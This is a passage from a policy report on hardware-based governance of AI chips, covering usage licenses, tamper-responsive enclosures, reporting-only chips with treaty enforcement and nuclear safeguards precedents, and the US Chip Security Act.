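| 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | 156% | 1,555% |

Weekly licenses would stop 10,000 chips long before they finished such a run, but a site with 100,000 chips could finish it with about a sixth of its allowance left. To prevent this, each license would have to cover less than about 5.8 days, and the site could then be sure of outlasting only outages shorter than that. A regulator might reasonably give the largest sites shorter licenses than everyone else, along with better backup connections.

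These figures also assume that the authorizer discovers the forbidden run on its first day. If the authorizer takes three weeks to notice, the operator gets three more weeks of renewals, and the length of the license hardly matters. Short licenses are much more useful to a regulator that has good information about what the chips are doing.

Theft differs because a thief has to unplug the chips to move them. A security block's allowance resets to zero when the chip next powers on, so the thief gets no licensed computing. In the firmware design, the chip also loses the rest of its current license, but it could start again with any unused licenses in its memory.

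This protection makes it harder for honest owners to recover from a power failure. A chip with security blocks cannot restart until the authorizer has signed new nonces, no matter how long its last license was. If a storm knocks out both the power and the network, the chips will stay off after the power returns until someone restores communication or delivers licenses by hand.

One version of the security block might avoid this, because it builds its nonce from a permanent block ID and a counter, without a random number. The authorizer should be able to predict these nonces and sign a few emergency licenses in advance. But the owner could save those licenses and use them after the authorizer has refused to issue more. Petrie raises the same stockpiling problem for the firmware design, and proposes that regulators issue new licenses only after a chip has attested that it has used the old ones.

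Hardware also limits how short a license can be. If a chip blows one eFuse per license and has 100 to spare, each license must last at least 18 days on average to cover a five-year life. With ten to spare, each must last six months. In the table's terms, a site of 100,000 chips with 18-day licenses could do about three times the threshold amount of work after its last renewal. The firmware design may therefore be unable to make licenses short enough for the largest sites, unless the chip has more secure memory than Petrie guesses or requests approval each time.

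Security blocks allow shorter license terms but create more work for the authorizer. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licenses per block per day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, which is too many for officials to review individually. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions, in which case people would only decide when to interrupt them.

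Blocks without cryptography need longer-lasting licenses because each license reveals part of the secret number they share with the authorizer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes monthly licenses for these blocks. A chip with both kinds of block would normally stop when the daily licenses for its cryptographic blocks ran out, so the monthly licenses would matter only if someone had defeated the cryptography.

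### What exists today

Licensing could build on security features already on sale, such as the H100's secure boot and attestation, but manufacturers designed these mainly to protect cloud customers' data from other customers and from the cloud company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Even on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips after the H100's, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. A license check would be poorly protected there, because the person with the strongest reason to attack it owns the whole server.

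Intel appears to have dropped On Demand, its commercial licensing scheme for extra functions on Xeon server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* relays a Phoronix report that Intel is discontinuing the program, and TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025. On Demand showed that a manufacturer can make functions of a finished chip depend on a license. It is weak evidence that a license could stop a determined owner, because it controlled optional extras such as a load balancer.

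The closest public prototype from 2026 may be a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). It implements an off-switch for two GPU platforms in RTL, the code engineers use to specify a circuit before manufacturing. The off-switch responds to an authenticated command, so it is a form of remote disablement and does not test the license cycle.

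Petrie's two designs exist only as papers, and neither paper reports a working version. In April 2026, Ansari classified embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated licensing that builds on the security features of existing chips as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research, but classified a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips as "requires R&D".

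## Chips that disable themselves when tampered with

The owner of a governed chip can take it to a laboratory and try to remove any unwanted part, such as a license check or the private key that signs the chip's reports. Self-disablement makes this pointless if the sensors in the chip's enclosure detect the attempt in time.

Engineers use three similar terms for protective enclosures. A *tamper-resistant* enclosure is hard to open. A *tamper-evident* one leaves a trace that an inspector can find later, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. A *tamper-responsive* one acts when someone breaks in, so only this kind can make a chip disable itself. One product can combine all three properties.

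Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Their research plan starts with one, which they think engineers could deploy within one to three years.

### Sensors, a monitor and a response

The most common sensor is a mesh of fine conductive lines in the walls of the enclosure. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) studies the meshes in hardware security modules, the hardened devices that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys. A monitoring circuit measures an electrical property of the mesh, such as its resistance, which changes if a drill cuts a line. Time domain reflectometry, a more sensitive method, sends a pulse along the line and examines the echoes.

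Some attacks, such as using a laser or a brief change in voltage, can make a circuit skip a security check without touching the mesh. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add sensors for light, radiation, voltage and temperature. They also suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that defeating one isn't enough.

The sensors need a battery because an attacker could otherwise unplug the chip before opening it. But batteries run down, so the designer has to decide whether a low battery counts as tampering. Treating it as tampering would eventually disable a chip left in a warehouse, but ignoring it would let an attacker wait until the battery dies and then open the chip.

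The mildest response to detected tampering is to erase the secret keys, which engineers call zeroization. A stronger response is to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe doing this with a surge of stored electricity that burns out critical circuits, or with a large number of antifuses, which are tiny open links that close permanently when the chip applies a high voltage. Manufacturers could add the surge circuit to existing chip designs, but they would have to build the antifuses into the chip itself.

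The enclosure could also produce the key. A *physically unclonable function* derives a secret number from small physical irregularities that nobody can reproduce. If those irregularities are in the mesh, anyone who damages the mesh also destroys the key, and no battery is needed. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key this way might take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks, so they would combine it with active sensors that respond in milliseconds.

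Heat makes this harder for AI chips. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to release that heat while keeping probes out. One idea is to pass cooling air through metal foam that has no straight path through it. Another is to seal a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and exchange heat at the wall.

### Precedents in security modules and nuclear weapons

For decades, security modules have erased their own keys when tampered with. The US government certifies them under the FIPS 140 standard, which has four levels. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, and Level 3 adds a response when someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, the module has to detect a break-in from any direction and cope with abnormal temperatures and voltages.

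Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. One of the Private Machines products works with HashiCorp's software, and HashiCorp has published a description of it as the first cloud-ready server with Level 4 certification. This is marketing, but it suggests that a protective enclosure can hold a working server, not just a small key-storage card.

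Nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices, but this is only modest evidence of their strength, because the makers disclose little about their defenses and a government that had broken one would probably keep quiet. In the best-known public attack on an older IBM module, in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758 through a flaw in its software interface. The attack did not require opening the enclosure, so the module's sensors had nothing to detect.

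The public evidence on other designs is also thin. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that senses intrusion from changes in radio signals inside an enclosure, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. They also cite reports of people defeating some of the seals used in nuclear monitoring. They still think it would be difficult to defeat the protections on a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed, particularly if the site has cameras.

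*AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, was not designed with state attackers explicitly in scope. A Level 4 certificate is therefore little evidence that an enclosure would resist a treaty partner with a national laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

Nuclear weapons provide an older precedent. Since the early 1960s, the United States has fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without authorization. Later versions lock up after too many wrong codes. Some weapons can also detect tampering and disable their own critical parts without a nuclear explosion. Most details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well these systems would work.

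The comparison between weapons and AI chips has limits even if the weapons' locks are excellent. A government locks its own weapons against thieves, terrorists and disobedient officers, who would have little time and probably only one weapon to work on. An AI chip's enclosure has to withstand the chip's owner, who has years to work on it and can practice on as many chips as it is willing to lose. A warhead also spends most of its life in storage, while an AI chip runs hot and has technicians regularly working around it.

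Several groups are trying to adapt these methods to AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the start-up TamperSec, jonathan h claims that its enclosures prevent even nanometer-scale changes to AI chips, which would be impressive if independent testers confirmed it. *AI Security Priorities* treats a tamper-resistant module containing a full GPU as a goal for future research. It cites leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance against state-level attackers will take 18 months to four years.

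*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight attempts to destroy graphics processors or similar targets with small explosive charges. About half clearly destroyed the chip, while others left it intact or had little effect, depending on the setup. The experimenters set off the charges deliberately, so the tests don't show whether sensors would recognize an attack. A commercial version would also need permits, trained staff, safe shipping containers and a disposal plan, which few data center operators seem likely to accept.

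### How many chips would false alarms destroy?

Petrie and Aarne say false alarms should be rare but don't give a rate, so the rates in this example are assumed. If each chip has a chance *f* of a false alarm per year, and alarms are independent, then a site that starts with *N* chips loses *N* × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*) of them in *t* years. The table shows losses for a hypothetical site with 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, where every alarm permanently disables one chip.

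| Assumed yearly false-alarm rate | Chips lost in the first year | Chips lost in five years | Value of chips lost in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 50 | $1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 100 | 499 | $15 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,901 | $147 million |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the site loses about two chips a week. Over five years, these losses cost 0.5% of the chips' purchase price, rising to nearly 5% if the false-alarm rate is 1%. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would tolerate a 1–2% increase in costs in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. A 1% false-alarm rate would therefore use up most of the 5% allowance, even before including the cost of the enclosures.

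An extra hundred lost chips might hardly stand out at a large site, where ordinary hardware failures are already frequent. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and that hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. That is at most 363 hardware interruptions, so a site with 100,000 chips and the same failure rate would have up to 42 a day, or about 15,300 a year. Most of Meta's interruptions presumably did not destroy a chip, however.

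Those breakdowns also cause false alarms, because technicians have to handle the hardware. If every interruption led to a repair, and one repair in a hundred set off a sensor by accident, the site would lose about 150 more chips a year. Some faults would be inside the enclosure, where nobody could fix them without triggering the response. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in each enclosure so it can keep working after a few failures.

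More sensors make the enclosure harder to defeat but raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose a chip has ten sensors, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm, and any one can trigger the response. The chip's yearly false-alarm rate is then almost 1%, and a site with 100,000 chips loses about 1,000 in the first year, compared with 100 if each chip had one sensor. The designer could require two sensors to agree, but an attacker who disabled all but one could then tamper with the chip without triggering the response.

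Larger enclosures make the losses less frequent but more severe. If each enclosure holds a rack of 72 chips and has a 0.1% yearly false-alarm rate, the site has about 1,400 enclosures and averages one or two false alarms a year. The average loss is still 100 chips a year, but each alarm costs about $2.2 million.

The example's weakest assumption is probably that alarms are independent. A cooling failure affects every chip in a hall, and an earthquake every chip in the building. If one hot afternoon set off the temperature sensors on 10,000 chips, the site would lose as many chips as it would expect to in a century at the 0.1% rate. An average rate from tests on individual chips would not reveal this risk.

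### Does a missing command channel prevent coercion?

Supporters can point out that nobody can order this kind of shutdown, because the tamper response that Petrie and colleagues propose takes no outside messages. A foreign government couldn't threaten to use it in a trade dispute, and there would be no shutdown key to steal. If the mechanism worked as intended, an owner who left the enclosure alone would never notice it. This is an advantage over a usage license, which gives its issuer some power even over owners who follow its terms.

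However, an attacker can sometimes trigger disablement remotely by changing the chip's surroundings. Data centers control their cooling with networked computers, and a hacker who broke into those computers could overheat a hall full of chips. If the chips permanently disabled themselves at high temperatures, the hacker would have an unintended remote off-switch.

To remedy this, a designer could reserve the destructive response for clearer signs of a break-in, such as a hole in the mesh. Under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, a Level 4 module could respond to abnormal temperatures or voltages by shutting down instead of erasing its keys. The same rule would work for an AI chip, which could restart once the room had cooled. The designer would still have to make sure an attacker couldn't use heat or cold to disable the mesh before breaking in.

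An intruder inside the building could trigger the tamper response by hand. This adds little danger if each chip has its own enclosure, because the intruder could also destroy ordinary chips with a hammer. But if one enclosure holds 72 chips, a single drill hole could ruin all of them.

Hidden triggers are more worrying. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might build in ways to sabotage AI chips on a particular signal or at a particular time. In an ordinary chip, a saboteur has to hide both a trigger and some means of doing damage. A self-disabling chip already contains a means of damage for a legitimate reason, so finding it wouldn't tell inspectors whether anyone planned sabotage. Disconnecting the chip from the network wouldn't stop a hidden timer. Inspectors could test and take apart a sample of finished chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that physical defenses are harder to verify than software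 or a chip's logical design.

One of Aarne and Petrie's proposals would have rival blocs build the enclosures for each other's chips, so that each bloc would want to make an enclosure the other could not open. This is a clever idea for enclosures that only reveal tampering. If the enclosures could also destroy the chips, each bloc would be running its most valuable computers inside a device that its rival had designed to be able to ruin them. Aarne and Petrie would reduce the risk of backdoors by keeping the maker away from the chips after delivery, but a timer built into the enclosure could trigger the destruction without the maker's access.

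They also consider nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc, so that an attacker would have to get through all of them. But if every enclosure could disable the chip, a false alarm or hidden trigger in any one of them would be enough to do so.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who originated the concept, calls for chips that block certain computations under rules that an authority could update perhaps every ten minutes. If someone cuts the chip open, it should become useless. Davidad also wants the rules to be public, so that the authority has no secret way to shut an owner down. The tamper response does not act on the authority's instructions, but it prevents the owner from removing a processor that does.

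So the argument against coercion applies to the tamper response on its own, but not to a chip whose enclosure protects a usage license, because the issuer can still stop the chip by refusing to renew the license.

### What the enclosure protects

A reporting-only chip needs physical protection too. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract a chip's keys and defeat the location check.

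A chip whose tamper response erases only the signing key remains reporting-only, since it can still compute at full speed, but a chip whose tamper response ruins the processor has an off-switch, even if it was sold purely as a reporting device. A buyer who is promised that the firmware contains no license check therefore still needs to know which parts of the chip the tamper response can erase or destroy.

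Reporting features and license checks need different responses to tampering because their attackers want different things. An attacker who wants to sign false reports needs the key, so erasing it defeats the attack. But someone who attacks a license check wants a working processor and may not care about the key.

Key erasure can stop such an attacker only if the chip needs the key to run. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the chip's firmware, or the settings it needs to work properly, with a key that comes from the enclosure. If the owner broke the enclosure, the chip couldn't start. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could use it to unlock every stolen chip of that type. Permanent disablement is therefore more attractive for enforcing a license.

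*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests a gentler response to voltage or laser glitches, in which circuits detect the glitch and reset the chip's usage allowance. After a false alarm, the owner would need a new license instead of a new chip. But the reset would not stop an attacker who had physically cut out the license check.

Protecting a model or its training data requires a larger enclosure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* extends tamper protection beyond the components that hold the keys because sensitive data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it, which makes the computing cores a target. A treaty party that only wanted trustworthy reports might need less protection, provided that nobody could tamper with the measurements before the chip signed them.

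### Erasing only the attestation key

For a reporting chip, erasing the attestation key seems clearly better than destroying the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each chip frequently send a signal that all is well, and investigating any chip that misses one. An inspector could then examine the chip, replace its enclosure if necessary and register a new key.

This means a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of the loss of a chip. At the 0.1% rate, the site with 100,000 chips would need about two inspections a week. Even after the hot afternoon that set off 10,000 alarms, all 10,000 chips would still work. Inspecting them all might take months, though, and until then their owner could not prove what they were doing.

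An owner could exploit the same leniency by triggering the alarm on purpose, which would leave the chip unmonitored and as fast as before. If the site normally had 100 false alarms a year, random variation would typically move the total up or down by about ten, so an owner might pass off 20 or 30 deliberate break-ins as bad luck. Even these would be risky if inspectors looked at each enclosure. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, and an owner could not plausibly explain that many alarms without a site-wide accident.

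Erasure also has to work before the attacker reads the key. The BSides Las Vegas talk argues for destruction over zeroization because it gives a stronger guarantee, especially against an adversary with unlimited time to study the chip. The stronger guarantee matters a great deal if the chip holds a valuable AI model, because the attacker needs only one copy. If every chip has its own attestation key, a stolen key lets the thief impersonate only one chip, so the thief would have to repeat the attack thousands of times to hide a large training run.

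Current chips may not be able to erase their keys so easily. NVIDIA says its GPU's private signing key is fused into the silicon during manufacturing. A fused key survives a loss of power, so the chip would need a way to overwrite or destroy the fuses. A future design could instead derive the key from the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure destroys the key.

If a chip has lost its keys and is awaiting a new one, inspectors could perhaps also use Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method to check that it is the chip in the registry and not a substitute. The method recognized individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It would need much larger tests before a treaty could depend on it, because a site with 100,000 chips offers many more chances to confuse one chip with another.

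## Reporting-only chips and the enforcement they depend on

A reporting-only chip can give outsiders good evidence about its use, but a government or treaty body has to act on that evidence. Aarne and Petrie call the simplest treaty of this kind a verification-based agreement. A group of states, ideally including every state that can make AI chips, would put flexHEG processors on at least a significant fraction of their data-center AI chips. They would use these processors to show that they were following agreed rules, but nothing on the chips would enforce the rules. Each state would comply because it expected the others to retaliate if it broke the rules or stopped providing proof.

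Aarne and Petrie admit that verification "cannot physically prevent rule violations" and cannot force anyone to verify. A state that wants to train a forbidden model can stop reporting and train it. The agreement therefore depends on how much other states can learn from the chips and what they are able and willing to do about a violation.

### What the chips can report

Attestation directly provides a chip's identity and firmware version, and the timing of its replies gives its rough location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. An owner who delays the replies only makes the location less certain, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator can then assume the worst. An owner with a fast private fiber line might make a chip look closer than it is if the servers' estimates assume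 ordinary internet delays.

The chip can also sign a running total of its clock cycles or arithmetic operations. Identifying the kind of work is harder. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that frontier training has a recognizable pattern, in which many chips run steadily near full speed and exchange data in characteristic ways. But an owner could disguise the pattern with irrelevant calculations or spread the job over several data centers. Reports that show which chips are connected to each other would make it harder to leave some out.

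Aarne and Petrie also suggest matching every publicly available model to a reported training run. A model without a match must have come from unreported computing. This check wouldn't catch a model that its developer kept secret.

The owner knows what each report contains and can refuse to send it. Aarne and Petrie see this as a safeguard against surveillance, but it also lets a violator withhold reports.

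### What outsiders can infer when reports stop

A chip may stop reporting because it has broken, lost power or been moved to another building, and a network fault can stop a whole site from reporting. If one chip in 10,000 stops, it has probably failed, but if all 10,000 stop at the same moment while the rest of the building is still online, an accident is less likely, and other states will want to see the site.

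Aarne and Petrie propose that each chip log when it was on and off, so that its owner would have to explain any gap to inspectors. A usage counter that the owner couldn't reset would be more informative, because it would show how much work the chip had done during the gap. Both the log and the counter are useful only if inspectors get to examine the chip again.

A missing report is also hard to prove to a third party. Anyone with the chip's public key can verify a signed report, but a report that never arrived has no signature to check. The accused state could claim that it sent the report and that its rival deleted it. This excuse would be much less plausible if the chips sent copies to several states.

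### From a missed report to a penalty

Suppose a treaty requires daily reports, and 10,000 registered chips at one site fail to send theirs. The treaty's monitoring body would first check its own servers and query the chips again. If the chips still didn't respond, it would ask the state for an explanation, perhaps within two days. The state might reply that an electrical substation had burned down.

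Inspectors would then have to visit to count the chips, compare them to a register, look for damage to the enclosures and read the power logs. Aarne and Petrie think retaliation also requires a register, because other states have to know who controls the chips involved in a violation. They also suggest tamper-resistant cameras, which could cover the days before the inspectors arrived. But the inspectors need the state's permission to enter. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would also prevent them from making these checks.

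Even a successful inspection may be inconclusive. Inspectors might find that 3,000 chips were missing but be unable to tell who took them or what the chips were now being used for. A political body would have to decide whether this was a violation and then agree on a penalty, and its members would have their own alliances and trade to consider. Meanwhile, the remaining chips could keep running at full speed, and a large site might finish a forbidden training run before the vote.

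Enforcing export controls takes fewer steps. The exporting country's trade ministry can investigate, reach a conclusion and refuse the next sale without consulting anyone, though it may need a foreign government's help to inspect the chips.

### What the penalties can do

Public accusation is quick and easy. It can embarrass a state that wants to seem reliable, and it may persuade other governments to support stronger measures. But a government that has openly decided to break the treaty has presumably already accepted the embarrassment.

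Stopping chip sales hurts more, particularly if the state cannot make its own chips, but the harm takes time because the chips already delivered keep working. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a state that could match the largest run on the day of the cutoff could manage only a quarter of the largest run's computation a year later, and a sixteenth after two years. Withholding spare parts and technical support would add to the damage. These penalties would be weaker against China, which can get chips from Huawei.

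Economic sanctions can extend to banking, energy and other trade. They also cost the countries that impose them, so some of those countries will look for exceptions.

The other side can also withdraw. Aarne and Petrie expect that retaliation would probably include withdrawal, and that everyone would be in more danger once the other states stopped verifying and complying. A rival could withdraw the same day without anyone's permission, and this speed is part of their argument that such an agreement could be stable. But a state that values the treaty is unlikely to abandon it over a violation as small as 500 missing chips, and a violator who understands this can cheat in small steps.

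### The record of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards have a similar division of labor. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) prohibits states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to a board of member states. The board calls on the offender to correct the problem and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can cut off assistance, ask for materials and equipment back, and suspend the offender's membership rights, but stronger measures are up to governments. There are few cases to learn from. A research center in Vienna counted six findings of non-compliance (VCDNP, 2022).

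In North Korea, the monitoring worked well at first. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspections began in 1992, and inspectors soon found signs of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused access to two sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal that June. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for new power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

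In late 2002, the United States said that North Korea had acknowledged a secret uranium program, and the international consortium building the reactors suspended fuel oil deliveries. The freeze then collapsed. North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out on December 27. It declared that it had left the NPT as of January 11, although the treaty requires three months' notice. The Security Council expressed "concern" in April 2003. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

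Iran's first case moved faster. NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group, dates the board's finding of non-compliance to September 2005 and the first UN sanctions to December 2006. More sanctions followed, and a 2015 deal suspended them in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program. The sanctions therefore gave other governments something to bargain with, though the deal came nine years after the first sanctions.

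The 2015 deal also prevented a Security Council veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. Under its "snapback" rule, a participant that accused Iran of a serious violation could start a 30-day countdown, after which the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that continued relief. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

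By then the inspectors had lost access. The board had found Iran in non-compliance again on June 12, 2025, a day before Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, a Bulgarian news report citing Reuters. The United States joined the strikes, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The strikes damaged the sites but also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. The National's *UN says IAEA lost oversight of Iran's nuclear programme after US-Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" at every declared facility and could no longer verify Iran's stock of centrifuges.

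The return of sanctions did not restore access. Britain, France, Germany and the United States stressed that the UN Charter obliges states to carry out the sanctions (UK government, 2025). However, Kossaify reports that the committee responsible for them had not met in a year and that Russia and China dispute their legality (*UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, but the Arms Control Association considers action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In October the agency's head was still asking for access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

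| Step | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993: finding of non-compliance to Security Council call to comply | 40 days | Inspectors still had only limited access |
| North Korea, 2002–2003: expulsion of inspectors to Security Council "concern" | 103 days | North Korea had already left the NPT |
| North Korea, 2003–2006: "concern" to sanctions | 3 years, 6 months | North Korea had tested a nuclear device |
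| Iran, 2005–2006: finding to first sanctions | 15 months | Iran did not comply, and more sanctions followed |
| Iran, 2025: start of snapback to return of sanctions | 30 days | Inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites a year later |
| Iran, 2025–2026: finding to referral to the Security Council | 15 months | Iran offered inspections only as part of a wider deal |

In both countries, inspectors found problems long before governments agreed on a response. Agreement was difficult partly because a lack of access proves little about what is happening inside. In its 2025 resolution, quoted by Saudi Gazette, the board said the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted any. A treaty body would face much the same problem if thousands of chips stopped reporting.

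Daily chip reports could reveal a problem sooner than occasional inspections, but they wouldn't make governments vote on a response any faster. Delay would also matter more than it does with nuclear weapons, because a large training run might take only weeks or months, while North Korea took almost four years to get from expelling inspectors to its first nuclear test.

A further problem for a treaty between the United States and China is that both can veto action by the Security Council, so penalties for a violation by one country would have to come from the other and its allies. A mechanism like snapback could help them act quickly. For example, chip shipments could stop automatically 30 days after an unexplained gap in a state's reports, unless the parties agreed to continue them. Iran's case suggests choosing penalties that a few suppliers can carry out, because a rule that formally restores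 sanctions cannot make every government apply them.

### Missing chips

A state could also cheat while appearing to cooperate, for example by reporting 1,000 chips stolen and then installing them in a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie call this the *missing chips problem* and note that the excuse is plausible only if some chips really do go missing. If honest owners almost never lost chips, a report of 1,000 stolen would itself be alarming.

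The table shows how much computing a state could hide by reporting chips as lost at a normal rate. It assumes that the state has a million governed chips, that every chip it declares lost is actually running in secret, and that each does 10^15 operations a second. The loss rates are also assumptions.

| Yearly loss rate that other states accept | Hidden chips after three years | Time they need for 10^26 operations |
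|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 10.6 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 386 days |
| 1% | 30,000 | 39 days |

Random variation would give a cheating state little additional cover. If the true loss rate were 0.1% and losses were independent, the state would lose about 1,000 chips a year, and that number would typically vary by about 30, so declaring 300 extra losses would stand out. But other states wouldn't know the true rate that precisely. If they thought it could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, a state that had lost only 500 chips could declare 1,500 lost and secretly use the other 1,000.

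A treaty could reduce this cover by requiring evidence. Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Without such a rule, a state could pass off hidden chips as ordinary hardware failures, which are probably much more common than thefts. The treaty could also count every missing chip as running at full speed and subtract that work from the state's computing allowance. This would penalize a state whose chips really had been stolen, but it would give every state a reason to guard its chips.

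Aarne and Petrie propose usage licenses as a more direct remedy. If a state declares certain chips lost, the issuer stops renewing their licenses, and other states can check this. An honest state loses nothing because it no longer has the chips, while a dishonest one can't use them once their current licenses run out. It could avoid this by saying the chips were not lost, but then it would have to show them to inspectors.

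In Petrie's design for future chips, license requests are anonymous, so the issuer would instead cut the state's total number of licenses. The state could then run the hidden chips only by leaving some of its declared chips idle, and the declared chips' reports would show the drop in use.

Although the remedy targets only missing chips, every chip would need the license check from the day of sale, because nobody can add one to a chip that has disappeared. All owners would then depend on the issuer for renewals, including those who had never lost a chip. States that chose reporting-only chips to avoid this dependence would lose that advantage. The license check would also have to withstand attacks by a state that had the hidden chips in its own laboratory, without inspectors present.

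### Smugglers and governments

Aarne and Petrie warn that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to sanctions or diplomatic pressure. A smuggler who has the chips can disconnect them and ignore every inquiry. Earlier reports would show when the chips disappeared and their last reported location, which might help investigators but wouldn't stop the chips from working.

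Reporting is therefore most useful for export control when buyers still have something to lose. A cloud company that wants to buy more chips next year has a good reason not to resell this year's chips if a location check would expose the sale. Aarne and Petrie expect this to reduce smuggling indirectly. Reporting would have little effect on a front company that places one order and then dissolves, and voluntary monitoring, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, would have even less. The exporter would have to vet such buyers before the sale or perhaps demand a large deposit. Usage licenses have a clear advantage here because they make a stolen or diverted chip less useful to whoever ends up with it.

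Treaties deal with governments, which cannot dissolve and reappear under another name. Most governments also want to keep trading with the other parties, so they have more to lose than a smuggler. A very determined government may still accept the penalties, as North Korea did.

A treaty should probably hold each government responsible for every chip registered in its territory, including chips that criminals steal. Otherwise, a government could let smugglers divert chips and then deny involvement. Small thefts would matter less for frontier training, since 300 chips would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. But the stolen chips could still run a dangerous model that someone else trained, so a treaty meant to prevent misuse would also need ordinary police work.

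## Why American chip legislation asks for location and not for an off-switch

The main American bill to require features in AI chips is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan measure against smuggling. It would require evidence that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another forbidden destination, but it would not disable those that have. The first version left more room for an off-switch. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, wanted a license check from the start and now plans a separate bill for it.

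### Foster's plan of May 2025

Foster is an Illinois Democrat and a former particle physicist. His plan had two parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Chips would verify which country they were in by contacting a secure server whenever they went online, and chips without the proper export license would not start up.

Tracking could build on technology already in use. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracks its own AI chips and others across its data centers for security. Foster wanted to give the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. Tom's Hardware thought that preventing chips from starting up would be significantly harder than tracking them, and Foster left the method to "more detailed discussions with the actual chip and module providers."

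A tracking feature that fails on a few chips is still useful, because officials can use the gaps in reporting to decide where to look. But if a boot check fails, it either shuts down an honest customer's chip or lets a smuggled one run.

Whether the license expires also matters. The bill mainly targets chips that go to a lawful buyer abroad and then on to China, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. A permanent license would still be valid in China, so to stop the chip, the license would have to expire or depend on the chip's location.

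Only tracking made it into the bill. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version on May 8, 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later with Foster and six others. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), a podcast released the same day as the House bill, describes Foster's legislation as letting data centers prove that their chips are present by answering cryptographic challenges.

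### How the bill changed

The first House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. License holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with.

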